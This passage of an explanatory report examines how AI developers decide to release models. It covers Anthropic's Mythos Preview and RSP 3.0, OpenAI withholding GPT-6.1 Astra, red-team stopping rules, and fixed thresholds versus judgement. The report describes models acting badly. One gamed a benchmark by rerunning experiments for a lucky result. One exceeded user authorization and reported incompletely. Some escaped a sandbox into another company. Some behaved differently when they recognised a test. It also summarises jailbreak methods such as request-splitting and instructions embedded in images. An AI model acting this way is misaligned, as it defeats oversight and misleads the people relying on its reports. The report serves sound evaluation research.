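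METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason in them to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even without pressure, the procedure was lopsided, because Anthropic did not contact the 11 people who answered "unlikely", some of whom may also have misunderstood the question.

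One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as negative. METR summarized the results more accurately by saying that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

METR rated the survey's small size a minor problem. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample of staff and all had answered no, as many as 17% of all staff might still answer yes, by the same calculation used for a refusal test with no failures. More seriously, METR doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. Its randomized trial on software developers' productivity had left it sceptical of surveys on this subject.

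Two other objections would remain even if the survey were perfect. The first is that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, and people only chose the direction, progress might still be fast enough to cause the dangers that worry Anthropic. METR marked itself "uncertain" about whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. Second, METR wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research will be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons biology, though it thought the assumption was probably correct.

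Anthropic gave METR information that ordinary readers did not have: the survey questions, an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this material added meaningful evidence for a lower risk, but still needed outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information and to veto publication, but Anthropic did neither. METR hopes that future agreements will allow only redactions.

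### What Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 changed

Later in February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old version focused on which AI Safety Level each model needed. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed each capability threshold, though it no longer names the thresholds after the levels. It must also assess overall risk more fully and publish this assessment in regular Risk Reports. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must publicly explain how the new model changes the analysis.

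The policy also replaces AI R&D-4 with two thresholds. The first is for models with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and Anthropic believes several of its past models would meet it. The second, for automated research, is much higher than AI R&D-4, which a model would have crossed if it could replace one junior researcher. To cross the research threshold, a model would have to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by compressing two years of progress into one.

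These changes make the decision depend less on any single test. If a model probably meets the sabotage threshold, Anthropic can work on the safeguards instead of arguing about exactly what the model can do. But an overall assessment of risk is harder to check than a list of thresholds and required protections, because readers have to follow the whole argument to see whether it justifies the conclusion.

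### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's first system card under the new policy was for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The model passed the time-series test that Opus 4.6 had failed, scored 0.65 on the second set of research tasks, and sped up the low-level code by a factor of 399 with the standard scaffold. Anthropic published these results only for comparison with earlier models.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low but acknowledged that this conclusion "involves judgment calls" (section 2.1). The model had saturated many of the most objective tests, so the company was left with performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and reports from its own staff, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable.

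Anthropic combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability index and compared the index's recent growth rate with its earlier one. This was another rule-out test, because if progress had not accelerated at all, AI could not have been accelerating it. But the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the period, so people had to work out why.

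Anthropic interviewed the researchers responsible for the gains and concluded that the gains came from human discoveries made without much help from AI. It regarded this as its most direct evidence but could not publish the details, which it shared only with outside reviewers. It also argued that speeding up individual researchers does not speed up progress by the same amount, since testing ideas also takes computing power. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that doubling the rate of progress would take roughly ten times that effect. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, the fourfold gain would speed progress up by only about 30%. This result depends on an estimate of how much researchers' output matters, and Anthropic did not set out that estimate in detail.

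Anthropic also repeated its staff survey, this time with 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that follow-up questions would lower these numbers, as they had before, but it did not ask any. In the Opus 4.6 survey, five of 16 people had given comparable answers before the follow-up. The proportions were almost the same, although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview far more capable, so the survey seems to be a poor way to distinguish models. METR had sent Anthropic its draft objections on 25 March, two weeks before the card appeared, which was perhaps too late for a redesign.

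The decision rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's view, formed by talking to employees and watching how research was going, that the model was not close to replacing the company's scientists and engineers. Anthropic admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible" to outsiders, so it described several of the model's mistakes as illustrations. While writing a technical tutorial, Mythos Preview made four separate factual errors, and some remained after it was asked twice to check its facts. It also reran performance experiments about 160 times, mostly on identical code, looking for a lucky measurement, and then recorded an outlier as its new best result. These are convincing examples of poor judgement, but a handful of selected failures can't show how often the model fails. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

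Anthropic nevertheless decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its skill at cyberattacks. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside testers reported that it had completed a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours, but that it failed a similar exercise on industrial equipment. Anthropic gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity.

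In a footnote to section 1.2, Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to limit the release. Anthropic based the decision on what the tests had revealed, but no score or threshold triggered it. The limited audience also let Anthropic loosen another safeguard. It monitors the partners for misuse but does not block their requests automatically, because people defending software need to do many of the same things as attackers. For models it releases generally, it plans to block clearly prohibited uses and many of the riskier ones.

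### Do these decisions rest on impressions?

Critics had noticed the shift towards judgement when Opus 4.6 came out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that, with formal tests no longer informative enough, "We're relying on vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions." He was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of an employee survey, though he thought that releasing the model was correct and that other developers' systems were worse. He was more concerned about using the same method again on a more dangerous model. In the second part of his review, he argued that the process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Claude Opus 5.

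*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a complaint about circular reasoning. Anthropic had disclosed that, under time pressure, its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. A model with harmful goals could in principle have interfered. Anthropic considered this unlikely, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals, but the post objects that the model used to help look for them may itself have them. The objection has some force, though Anthropic also believed, independently of these tests, that its training methods were unlikely to produce such a model.

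Anthropic argues for using judgement because a fixed set of tasks represents a job poorly. Its threshold concerned work that lasts for weeks, with vague instructions and competing priorities, while its automated tasks measured something narrower. Anthropic expected that observing a model's effect on real research would be cheaper than building new tests and ultimately more accurate. It also noted that it already relied on experts in other areas, such as red teaming and uplift trials in biology.

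That is a good argument for asking people who use the model, but it doesn't justify a badly designed survey. Several of METR's improvements (neutral wording, more respondents and an answer for very low probabilities) would have taken Anthropic little effort. Independent review would help too, since METR found a miscounted answer that readers could not have found from the published documents. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can request an external review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 edition and urges it to request one next time.

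### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. The reason was how the model behaved when carrying out tasks for users, not a dangerous ability. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized or for how it told them about the work it had done.

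Suppose a company asks a model to repair its booking website, but the password it provides doesn't open the customer database. The model can stop and ask for access, or it can search an employee's files for another password. If it searches the files and then reports only that the website is working, the company may not find out that it exceeded its instructions. These two shortfalls, exceeding instructions and reporting incompletely, are worse in combination because accurate reports are one of the main ways users can catch a model that has gone too far.

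Jain said there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up on a task when it becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. The problem resembles refusal and over-refusal. A model that stopped at every obstacle would never exceed its authority, but it would be useless for long tasks. OpenAI could in principle set limits on both how often the model does something unauthorized and how often it gives up when a permitted route is still open. As with refusals, OpenAI would also have to consider severity, since reading the wrong file is much less serious than breaking into another company.

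OpenAI had recent experience of both. CBS News reported that its models had looked up public information on the websites of two US government agencies, and that in the summer two models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. The news of GPT-6.1 Astra came during an argument about whether to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down and accept external evaluation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed the idea. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks thought the warnings were "becoming a panic". CBS News did not quote anyone outside OpenAI on whether holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was right.

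In the statement that CBS News quotes, Jain gave no test, score or required level, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the "bar" was a numeric limit or the overall judgement of the people who reviewed the model. If OpenAI later releases GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing the bar, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed the bar.

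## How testers decide that risk understanding has converged

When test scores cannot settle a release decision, more depends on what testers find by searching for problems. Red teamers could keep searching for years, so someone has to decide when they have learned enough. One possible rule is to stop at convergence, when further testing no longer materially changes the assessment of a model's risks. The trick of splitting a harmful request into five parts changed the directors' view of Heron, for example, but a twentieth way of getting it to write a rude limerick would not.

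### Three things that can stabilise

A risk assessment includes a list of known failures, estimates of how often each failure occurs and how much harm it does, and the opinions of the people who judge the result. Any of these can stabilise while the other two are still changing. In the table, three invented teams each test a model for four weeks. Every week, each team measures the success rate of an attack it found at the start, and six assessors vote on whether the risk is low.

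| Team | New kinds of failure | Success rate of the attack | Assessors who call the risk low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ash | 9, 3, 0, 0 | 45%, 20%, 50%, 30% | 2, 5, 1, 4 |
| Birch | 6, 7, 5, 6 | 31%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 5, 2, 4, 1 |
| Cedar | 8, 6, 9, 7 | 10%, 40%, 25%, 60% | 6, 6, 6, 6 |

Ash has stopped finding new kinds of failure, but it tries its attack only 20 times a week, so it can't tell whether the attack works a fifth of the time or half the time. Birch repeats its attack thousands of times and knows the success rate well, but it still finds several new kinds of failure every week. Cedar's assessors have all agreed from the start, even though their list of failures is still growing and the measured success rate keeps changing. They may share a mistaken assumption, or perhaps nobody wants to be the one who delays the launch.

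According to OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, red teaming alone cannot quantify how likely a model is to produce harmful content or how severe the harm would be. Expert red teaming covers many areas of risk but none in depth. The developer uses its findings as "seeds" to generate more examples of the same problem and build a scored test. In one example from *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits. OpenAI then built evaluations of whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could decrypt it.

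The organisers of a red-teaming contest at the hacker conference DEF CON made a similar distinction. On the second day, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, they added a harder level that required entrants to collect hundreds of samples to show a statistically significant potential for the model to misbehave. One bad answer is enough to list a failure, but it is little evidence of how often the failure happens.

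A long list of distinguished testers shows who looked at a model, but not whether they thought it was ready. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside red teamers and the developer may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. In *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors*, OpenAI thanks 25 red teamers by name and adds that taking part does not mean endorsing its deployment plans or policies.

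### What developers have published about stopping

No developer appears to have published a definition of convergence or a rule for using it to decide when to stop testing. Ahmad and colleagues do not use the word, and neither does OpenAI in its submissions to US agencies or Microsoft in its main account of its red teaming.

OpenAI describes rounds of testing with different purposes. In early rounds, red teamers may use a model without safeguards to learn what the model can do. Later rounds look for gaps in the safeguards and for residual risks. OpenAI does not say how many rounds without a serious finding would be enough. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) describes red teaming as a way to learn about risks that the company cannot yet quantify, and scored tests as one input to its choice of which model versions to deploy.

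OpenAI also keeps looking for risks after release. In an update for the 2023 AI safety summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote that "there are also limits to what anyone can learn in a lab", and described how it monitors for unexpected abuse after release. Its report to the OECD adds that it may repeat red teaming periodically, after changes to infrastructure or code, or in response to threats. A judgement before release that risk understanding has converged would therefore be provisional.

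Outside researchers have noticed the missing stopping rule. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of case studies and research papers, organised its analysis partly around the question "What is the success criterion?" The researchers also cautioned that companies may use evaluation techniques they do not publish, so a developer could have an unpublished stopping rule. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, conclude that red teaming needs to be paired with externally specified thresholds and with accountability for the risks it uncovers.

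### Saturation in qualitative research

Social scientists who interview people have long faced the same problem, because there is always someone else to interview. In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss proposed a stopping point called saturation. The researcher sorts observations into categories while still collecting them, and uses the gaps to decide where to look next. A category is saturated when the researcher learns nothing new about its properties from further data.

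In *Organization Matters*, an interview study of red teamers, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) sorted the interviewees' answers into 266 codes, or labelled observations, and grouped these into 31 categories. A researcher could check a study like this for saturation by counting the new codes each further interview added. If the last five interviews added none, another five of the same sort probably wouldn't add many.

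A red team can do the same with its findings. "Splitting a request into innocent parts" would be a category, and its properties might include how many parts are needed, which subjects it works on and whether the filters detect it. After one example, the team knows little more than that the category exists. If the last 30 examples revealed nothing new about these properties, the category is saturated. This test is stricter than checking whether any new category has appeared.

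Glaser and Strauss also told researchers to seek out groups that were as different as possible before declaring saturation. A team that interviews only similar people will soon stop hearing anything new. This suggests that when red teamers stop getting new findings, they should change their methods and recruit different people, and end testing only if that also produces nothing new.

Saturation is still a judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as new. A team with only one category, "jailbreaks", could claim saturation on the first day. The method also doesn't measure how common a failure is.

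Convergence is also hard to judge because developers fix models during the research. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) used grounded theory to study people who attack language models. Its participants saw developers block methods of attack from week to week, yet none doubted that red teaming would keep succeeding. Even a complete description of the attacks that work might be out of date within a week. The participants also differed on what result was good enough. Professionals looked for ways in which the model fails, while hobbyists often just wanted to make it obey, so the two groups would probably stop at different points even if they were testing the same model.

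### The Good-Turing estimate

Saturation gives no figure for what remains unseen. The statistician I. J. Good published one in 1953, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. Someone who has caught several hundred butterflies may want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet in the collection. If *N* is the number of butterflies caught and *n*₁ is the number of species caught exactly once, then

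chance that the next one is a new species ≈ *n*₁ / *N*.

Suppose a red team has recorded 400 findings and sorted them into kinds, 12 of which have turned up only once. The chance that the next finding is of a new kind is about 12/400, or 3%.

Of the 400 findings, 12 are the only one of their kind, so a finding picked at random has a 3% chance of being a kind that doesn't appear among the other 399. This method works because the next finding, if it comes from the same source, should have about the same chance of being a new kind. The estimate is rough because 12 is a small number. An equally good team could easily have seen 7 or 18 such kinds, which would give about 2% or 4.5%.

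The 3% applies to findings, not attempts. If the team needs 50 prompts on average to get one finding, it can expect a new kind of finding about once every 1,700 prompts. An attacker who automates prompts might send that many in an afternoon.

Testers also can't tell from the estimate how many kinds are still unseen. There might be a dozen, each accounting for 0.25% of all findings, or nearly 300, each accounting for 0.01%. Both are consistent with 12 kinds seen once. The formula also counts every kind equally, regardless of severity, so an unseen kind could be harmless, such as a new sort of limerick, or dangerous, such as instructions for a pathogen.

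The calculation relies on several assumptions that red teaming tends to break:

- *The findings are independent.* Someone who discovers a trick will usually try it again with small changes. If every tester submitted each finding along with one variation, no kind would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero, although nobody had learned anything more about the model.
- *All the findings come from the same source, including the next one.* If the first 400 came from employees typing in English, 3% is not an estimate for criminals working in Thai.
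- *The model stays the same.* Suppose 300 of the findings came from older snapshots and only 100 from the version due for release, in which nine kinds have turned up once. For that version alone, the chance that the next finding is of a kind not yet seen in it is 9%.
- *Testers classify findings consistently.* With ten very broad kinds, each would probably appear many times and the estimate would be zero. If the team called every finding a kind of its own, the estimate would be 100%.

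A team can reduce some of these problems by drawing attacks at random from a large pool and having people who did not run the tests sort the results. The estimate then describes that pool fairly well, but an attacker can choose something outside it. A high value is therefore more informative than a low one. If 120 of 400 findings (30%) had appeared only once, the search would clearly be unfinished, whereas a value of 3% might only mean that the testers kept repeating themselves.

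### Microsoft's rounds of testing and repair

Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack a system, developers repair it, and testers attack it again "until the system is robust to a wide range of attacks". Microsoft used this approach for its Phi-3 language models. The condition for ending the cycles comes closest to a published stopping rule in these accounts, but it does not specify how wide the range of attacks must be or how well the system must withstand them.

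Repairs make it harder to tell whether risk understanding has converged. If a system yields 30 findings in one round and 3 in the next, the repairs may have worked, or they may have blocked only the particular prompts that the testers knew. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that repairs can create new risks. A filter meant to stop poisoners might block questions from a parent whose child has just swallowed tablets. Testers must therefore test again after making repairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continually attacking and defending a system may make it harder to attack than a single round of red teaming would.

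After finding a failure, testers may still not know how likely the prompt is to produce a harmful answer again, why it worked and which other prompts would do the same, or whether everyone would count the result as harm. Repeating the prompt can help them estimate the likelihood. In one operation, Microsoft's testers looked for gender bias in an image generator by sending prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss" 50 times each and labelling the people in the pictures by hand. However, repeating a prompt will not explain why it worked or settle a dispute about harm.

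Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. If so, no amount of testing and repair will remove every possible failure from the model.

They therefore recommend a goal from computer security: making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Suppose a scammer can earn $500 by misusing a chatbot. If doing so takes ten minutes, the developer has more work to do, but if it takes an expert three weeks, the scammer will probably find easier work. This goal gives testers a reason to stop while failures remain. It suits crimes committed for money better than attacks by people who want to cause harm and will accept a loss to do it. Whether a developer has met the goal also depends on the easiest attack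 that anyone will find, and testers know only the easiest one they have found so far. Microsoft's team reports that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones or better, so a developer should not assume that testers found all the easy attacks early.

These lessons come from the experience of one company's team, not from experiments comparing stopping rules. They are good evidence that fixing a problem can cast doubt on an earlier assessment, but they don't show how many rounds a typical product needs.

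### How time and pressure end the search

Ren and colleagues found that testing often ended for reasons that had little to do with what the testers had learned. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, two of them in pilot interviews. Some worked for technology companies or outside testing firms, and others were university researchers or government advisers.

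Of the 15 people in the main study, 11 described testing that began after the software had been built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive changes and a missed launch date. One tester said that on the fifth day his boss hinted that the red team should let the system's defenders, the "blue team", win to avoid trouble later.

Another tester worked on weather forecasting software. His team found a way into the system, paused the sensors that supplied its AI, and made the software report weather disasters that had never happened. The tester said the defenders had no way to repair the flaw. The company's leaders first thought the false reports might be useful publicity on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. A chart of new findings would then have fallen to zero, just as it would if the testers had run out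 of problems to find.

Testers can also finish a task that was too narrow. One expert testing a government-built chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. Trying every term would cover the list, but it would not show whether the chatbot could give a harmful answer in ordinary words. Another tester's team, at a social media company, limited even its discussions to the keywords its members had been assigned.

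Some employers had little incentive to look further. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender and the safest company would give its customers a poorer product. Such a company would stop testing once it had satisfied the regulator, even if its testers wanted to try more.

Many red teams were also small and inexperienced. More than half of the people interviewed had done this work for less than a year. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. If a team like that stops finding problems after a week, it may have run out of ideas.

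The study was small, recruited participants partly through one another, and mostly covered the testers' side. Many of the testers worked on specialised products, such as a virtual fitting room or a therapy chatbot, so their experience may not be typical of the companies with the most capable models. But the pressures they describe can arise wherever a manager wants to meet a launch date. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, when changes are easier to make, and doing research with users to find harms that testers would not think of. Their findings also suggest that the person who declares convergence, and so ends testing, should not be responsible for meeting the launch date.

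### False convergence

False convergence occurs when findings stop changing even though important risks remain undiscovered or poorly measured. A developer that has found nothing new needs to ask whether its tests would have revealed a further risk if there had been one.

Testers with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same things. The organisers of the DEF CON contest required entries in English because the judges had trouble grading samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean, so no number of entrants could have added a failure in Korean to the list. Testers who are close to the developers can also miss things. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red teamers who know how a model was trained look for faults suggested by the training and become less creative.

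Comparing the findings of two teams that work separately can show how much each one misses. Suppose one team finds 30 kinds of failure, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the kinds that exist, the total is 24 divided by 0.6, or 40. The two teams have found 36 between them, so about four remain. (Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch.) But if both teams learned from the same manual, their lists will overlap more, and the calculation will underestimate what remains.

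Testers who use a single method can miss whole areas of risk. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepted both text and images, and found that it usually refused to produce illegal content when asked in text but often complied when similar instructions were written on an image. A team that tested only with text might well have reported convergence. Automated methods can also extend a manual search. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one language model to attack another and found kinds of failure beyond those in earlier manual testing, but did not promise to find every critical oversight.

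What an automated search finds also depends on how it chooses each test. In *CART* (2026), one model generates attacks, another responds and a third judges the responses, and each result helps to determine what to try next. This adaptive search found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts, with a higher average risk, for every model that had a baseline. The difference was greatest in tests of agents, where an important failure may occur in a tool call and never appear in the final answer. A developer that replays its old prompts and finds nothing new has therefore learned mainly that those prompts no longer reveal new failures. The paper states that its results do not estimate failure rates in real use, so a developer that finds more failures with an adaptive search still has to estimate how often they would occur.

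A short quiet period is also weak evidence. Suppose new kinds of failure appear at random, on average once every two weeks. The chance of finding none in a given week is 61%, so the team should expect a quiet final week before a fixed launch date even if the search is far from finished. The team would need about six quiet weeks to show with 95% confidence that new kinds appear less often than that. The calculation is the same as for a refusal test with no failures. A team that stops at its first quiet week has an 85% chance of stopping within two weeks.

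Findings may also fall because the model has become harder to test, without necessarily becoming safer. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic found that models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew larger, while the other types it tested showed no such trend. This is partly good news, because attackers would have a harder time too. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that as models become more capable, people need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous, so a tester without a chemistry degree might see a new and serious failure and not recognise it.

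Changes between rounds can make old results irrelevant. Ahmad and colleagues note that snapshots with no safeguards, or only some, do not represent the safety of the released product. Even a version with all its safeguards may lack the monitoring and enforcement that users will encounter. Testers can examine the full product only after release, which is too late to inform the release decision. A sensible compromise is to restart the count of quiet weeks after any change that could plausibly affect the risks, and to leave time in the schedule for that.

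More testing may not help if the model can recognise a test, as GPT-5.2 could with traditional ones, and behaves more cautiously during it. Ten independent red teams could then all find nothing because they had all triggered the same cautious behaviour.

### Understood but unacceptable

Testers' understanding of a risk can converge even when the risk is too high to accept. Suppose Heron's testers repeat the five-request trick 10,000 times and measure a success rate of 70%. They find no other serious failures in two months, and every assessor agrees that the answers would help someone grow a pathogen. All three parts of the assessment have stabilised, but the directors should not release the model in that state.

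*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", until better mitigations exist. More testing would end such a pause only if it showed that the risk was smaller than the developer had thought.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that organisations benefit greatly from knowing how a system could fail before they deploy it, but do not need to address every risk that red teamers identify. For example, a developer might knowingly release an AI museum guide that sometimes gets the date of a vase wrong. It might also release the guide without having found all its failures, if the worst of them could do little harm. How much convergence a developer needs therefore depends on how much harm an undiscovered failure could do.

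### A record that outsiders could check

Outsiders can't assess a developer's claim that its testers stopped finding new risks unless they know how the testers searched. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* provides a set of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), these questions cover the threat testers have in mind, the vulnerability they are looking for, their access and the criteria for success. Ahmad and colleagues add that a developer may disclose which versions it tested and when, who the testers were, and examples that influenced its decisions.

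A claim of convergence needs some further records, because it concerns how the findings changed over time.

| Record | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- |
| A stopping rule, dated before testing began | Whether the team followed its own rule or simply ran out of time |
| Every attempt, including failed ones, with the date, tester, method and model version | Whether findings fell because people searched less or the model changed |
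| The kind assigned to each finding, and the rules for assigning it | Whether "nothing new" depends on very broad categories |
| Repeated trials of each serious failure, with numbers of attempts and successes | Whether the estimates of frequency have stabilised |
| Each assessor's opinion, written before any group discussion | Whether the assessors agreed independently |
| Every repair and the tests that followed it | Whether the results apply to the version due for release |
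| The reason testing ended, in the testers' own words | Whether a manager called it off |

Published research already contains parts of such a record. In 2022, Anthropic released 38,961 red-team attacks for others to analyse, along with its instructions, statistical methods and an account of the uncertainties. *CART* records in full how each finding arose from earlier tests. Keeping similar records during pre-release testing should be practical for developers.

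Publishing everything would be unwise, since Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse a model. A developer could instead publish the stopping rule and the weekly counts, and show the full log to an independent reviewer. The reviewer could bring in a new team with different skills and ask the developer to predict what it will find. If the developer's estimate is 3%, the new team's next 100 findings should include no more than about three new kinds, and 15 would mean that the search had not converged.

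## Fixed numbers and overall judgement compared

Good records let outsiders see how a developer reached its decision, but the developer still has to choose between using fixed numbers and relying on a group's judgement. Supporters of fixed numbers argue that the numbers bind the developer before commercial pressure peaks, that outsiders can check them, and that they allow comparison between developers. Supporters of judgement reply that people can consider things nobody foresaw when choosing the numbers.

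### Binding the developer in advance

The pressure to release a model usually grows as the launch approaches. By then the developer has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to launch something similar. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Eight days later it released a major new model, Claude Fable 5. The timing doesn't show that the filing influenced the launch, but a company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid delays. A rule written a year earlier, before anyone knew which model it would delay, is less exposed to this pressure.

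In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue on similar grounds for thresholds of intolerable risk. They consider these thresholds one of the few mechanisms that might make a company willing to refuse a release, and recommend setting them with a margin of safety.

However, whoever writes a rule can usually rewrite it. Anthropic changed the cutoff for its virus-protocol trial between models, and its Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 replaced a research threshold soon after Claude Opus 4.6 came close to it. Both changes may have been improvements, since early thresholds are often crude. But when a developer changes a threshold just as a model approaches it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer has learned something or given in to pressure. Applying changes only to models whose training has not begun would partly solve this, because the developer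 could not loosen the rule for the model it is about to sell.

A developer can also keep to its rule and avoid the constraint by choosing a test that every recent model passes.

### Checking and comparing the numbers

People who disagree about much else can agree that a score of 973 is below a target of 980. Anyone with the prompts, the grader and the model can also rerun the test, but there is no equivalent way to check a director's opinion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

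Outsiders rarely have the prompts, so they can confirm only that the published score is above the published threshold. The developer may also keep some safeguards secret. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against certain requests about developing language models. In a statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Anthropic called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to notify users whenever these safeguards intervened. Until then, an outside tester could not have known which results the safeguards had affected.

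Comparing developers requires the same test, grader and arrangement of filters. OpenAI's 100% target for GPT-4V, for example, cannot be compared with the 90% requirement in the Chinese standard.

Fable 5 complicates comparisons further because when its filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they pass it to a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 answers a chemistry question, one grader could record a refusal by Fable 5 and another an answer by the service. Anthropic's launch announcement reported cybersecurity results from a mode that blocked such requests instead of passing them to another model, as happens for users.

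These safeguards also affected independent tests of the model's abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from 2nd to 94th. On a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those diverted to it, for a combined 22.0%. These figures imply that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. The article points out that a score without the filters would describe a version the public cannot use. When the filters are on, the score describes a mixture of two models that will change whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters.

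### When a test becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In release testing, this can happen through selection or training. A developer that tests many snapshots and releases the one that passes will tend to pick one that passed partly by luck. Training to pass the test can do more lasting damage, because it changes how well the score predicts the model's behaviour outside the test.

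Suppose a developer requires a model to refuse 97% of the harmful requests in a test, but the test resembles only half of the harmful requests that users will send. The developer has two versions of the model.

| | Refuses requests like those in the test | Refuses other harmful requests | Refuses overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 99% | 88% | 93.5% |
| Version B | 96% | 94% | 95% |

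Version A passes and version B fails, although version B is safer in use. This can happen without cheating, since the team behind version A may have studied its failures on the test and written similar examples for the next round of training. Before the target existed, nobody had a special reason to work on the requests in the test, so the score was probably a better guide to how a model handled other requests.

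There seems to be little direct evidence of Goodhart's law in release tests, perhaps because developers rarely publish both the test and what they trained on. Some recent results are consistent with it. When OpenAI's researchers used its existing tests to forecast changes in disallowed content, the tests did about as well as a coin toss, but they used unusually difficult prompts, which might also explain the result. A clearer, small-scale example is Claude Mythos Preview, which kept rerunning a performance experiment in search of a lucky result. If developers let models do more of their engineering, the models may also learn to aim at the release test.

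A developer can reduce the effect of Goodhart's law on its test by keeping the prompts secret from the training team and replacing them regularly. Doing so also makes the result harder for the public to check, which weakens one of the reasons for using a number.

Overall judgement can also skew what teams work on. If a committee always asks whether testers found a universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour), the teams that report to it will learn to concentrate on universal jailbreaks and may neglect narrower ones.

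### What people can weigh that a rule cannot

People can act on findings that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, as Heron's directors could with the five-part trick and as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos Preview.

People making an overall judgement can also weigh how serious a failure is in context, which a refusal rate does not measure. A rule can include severity only if its writers have defined severity grades in advance and have a reliable way to assign them.

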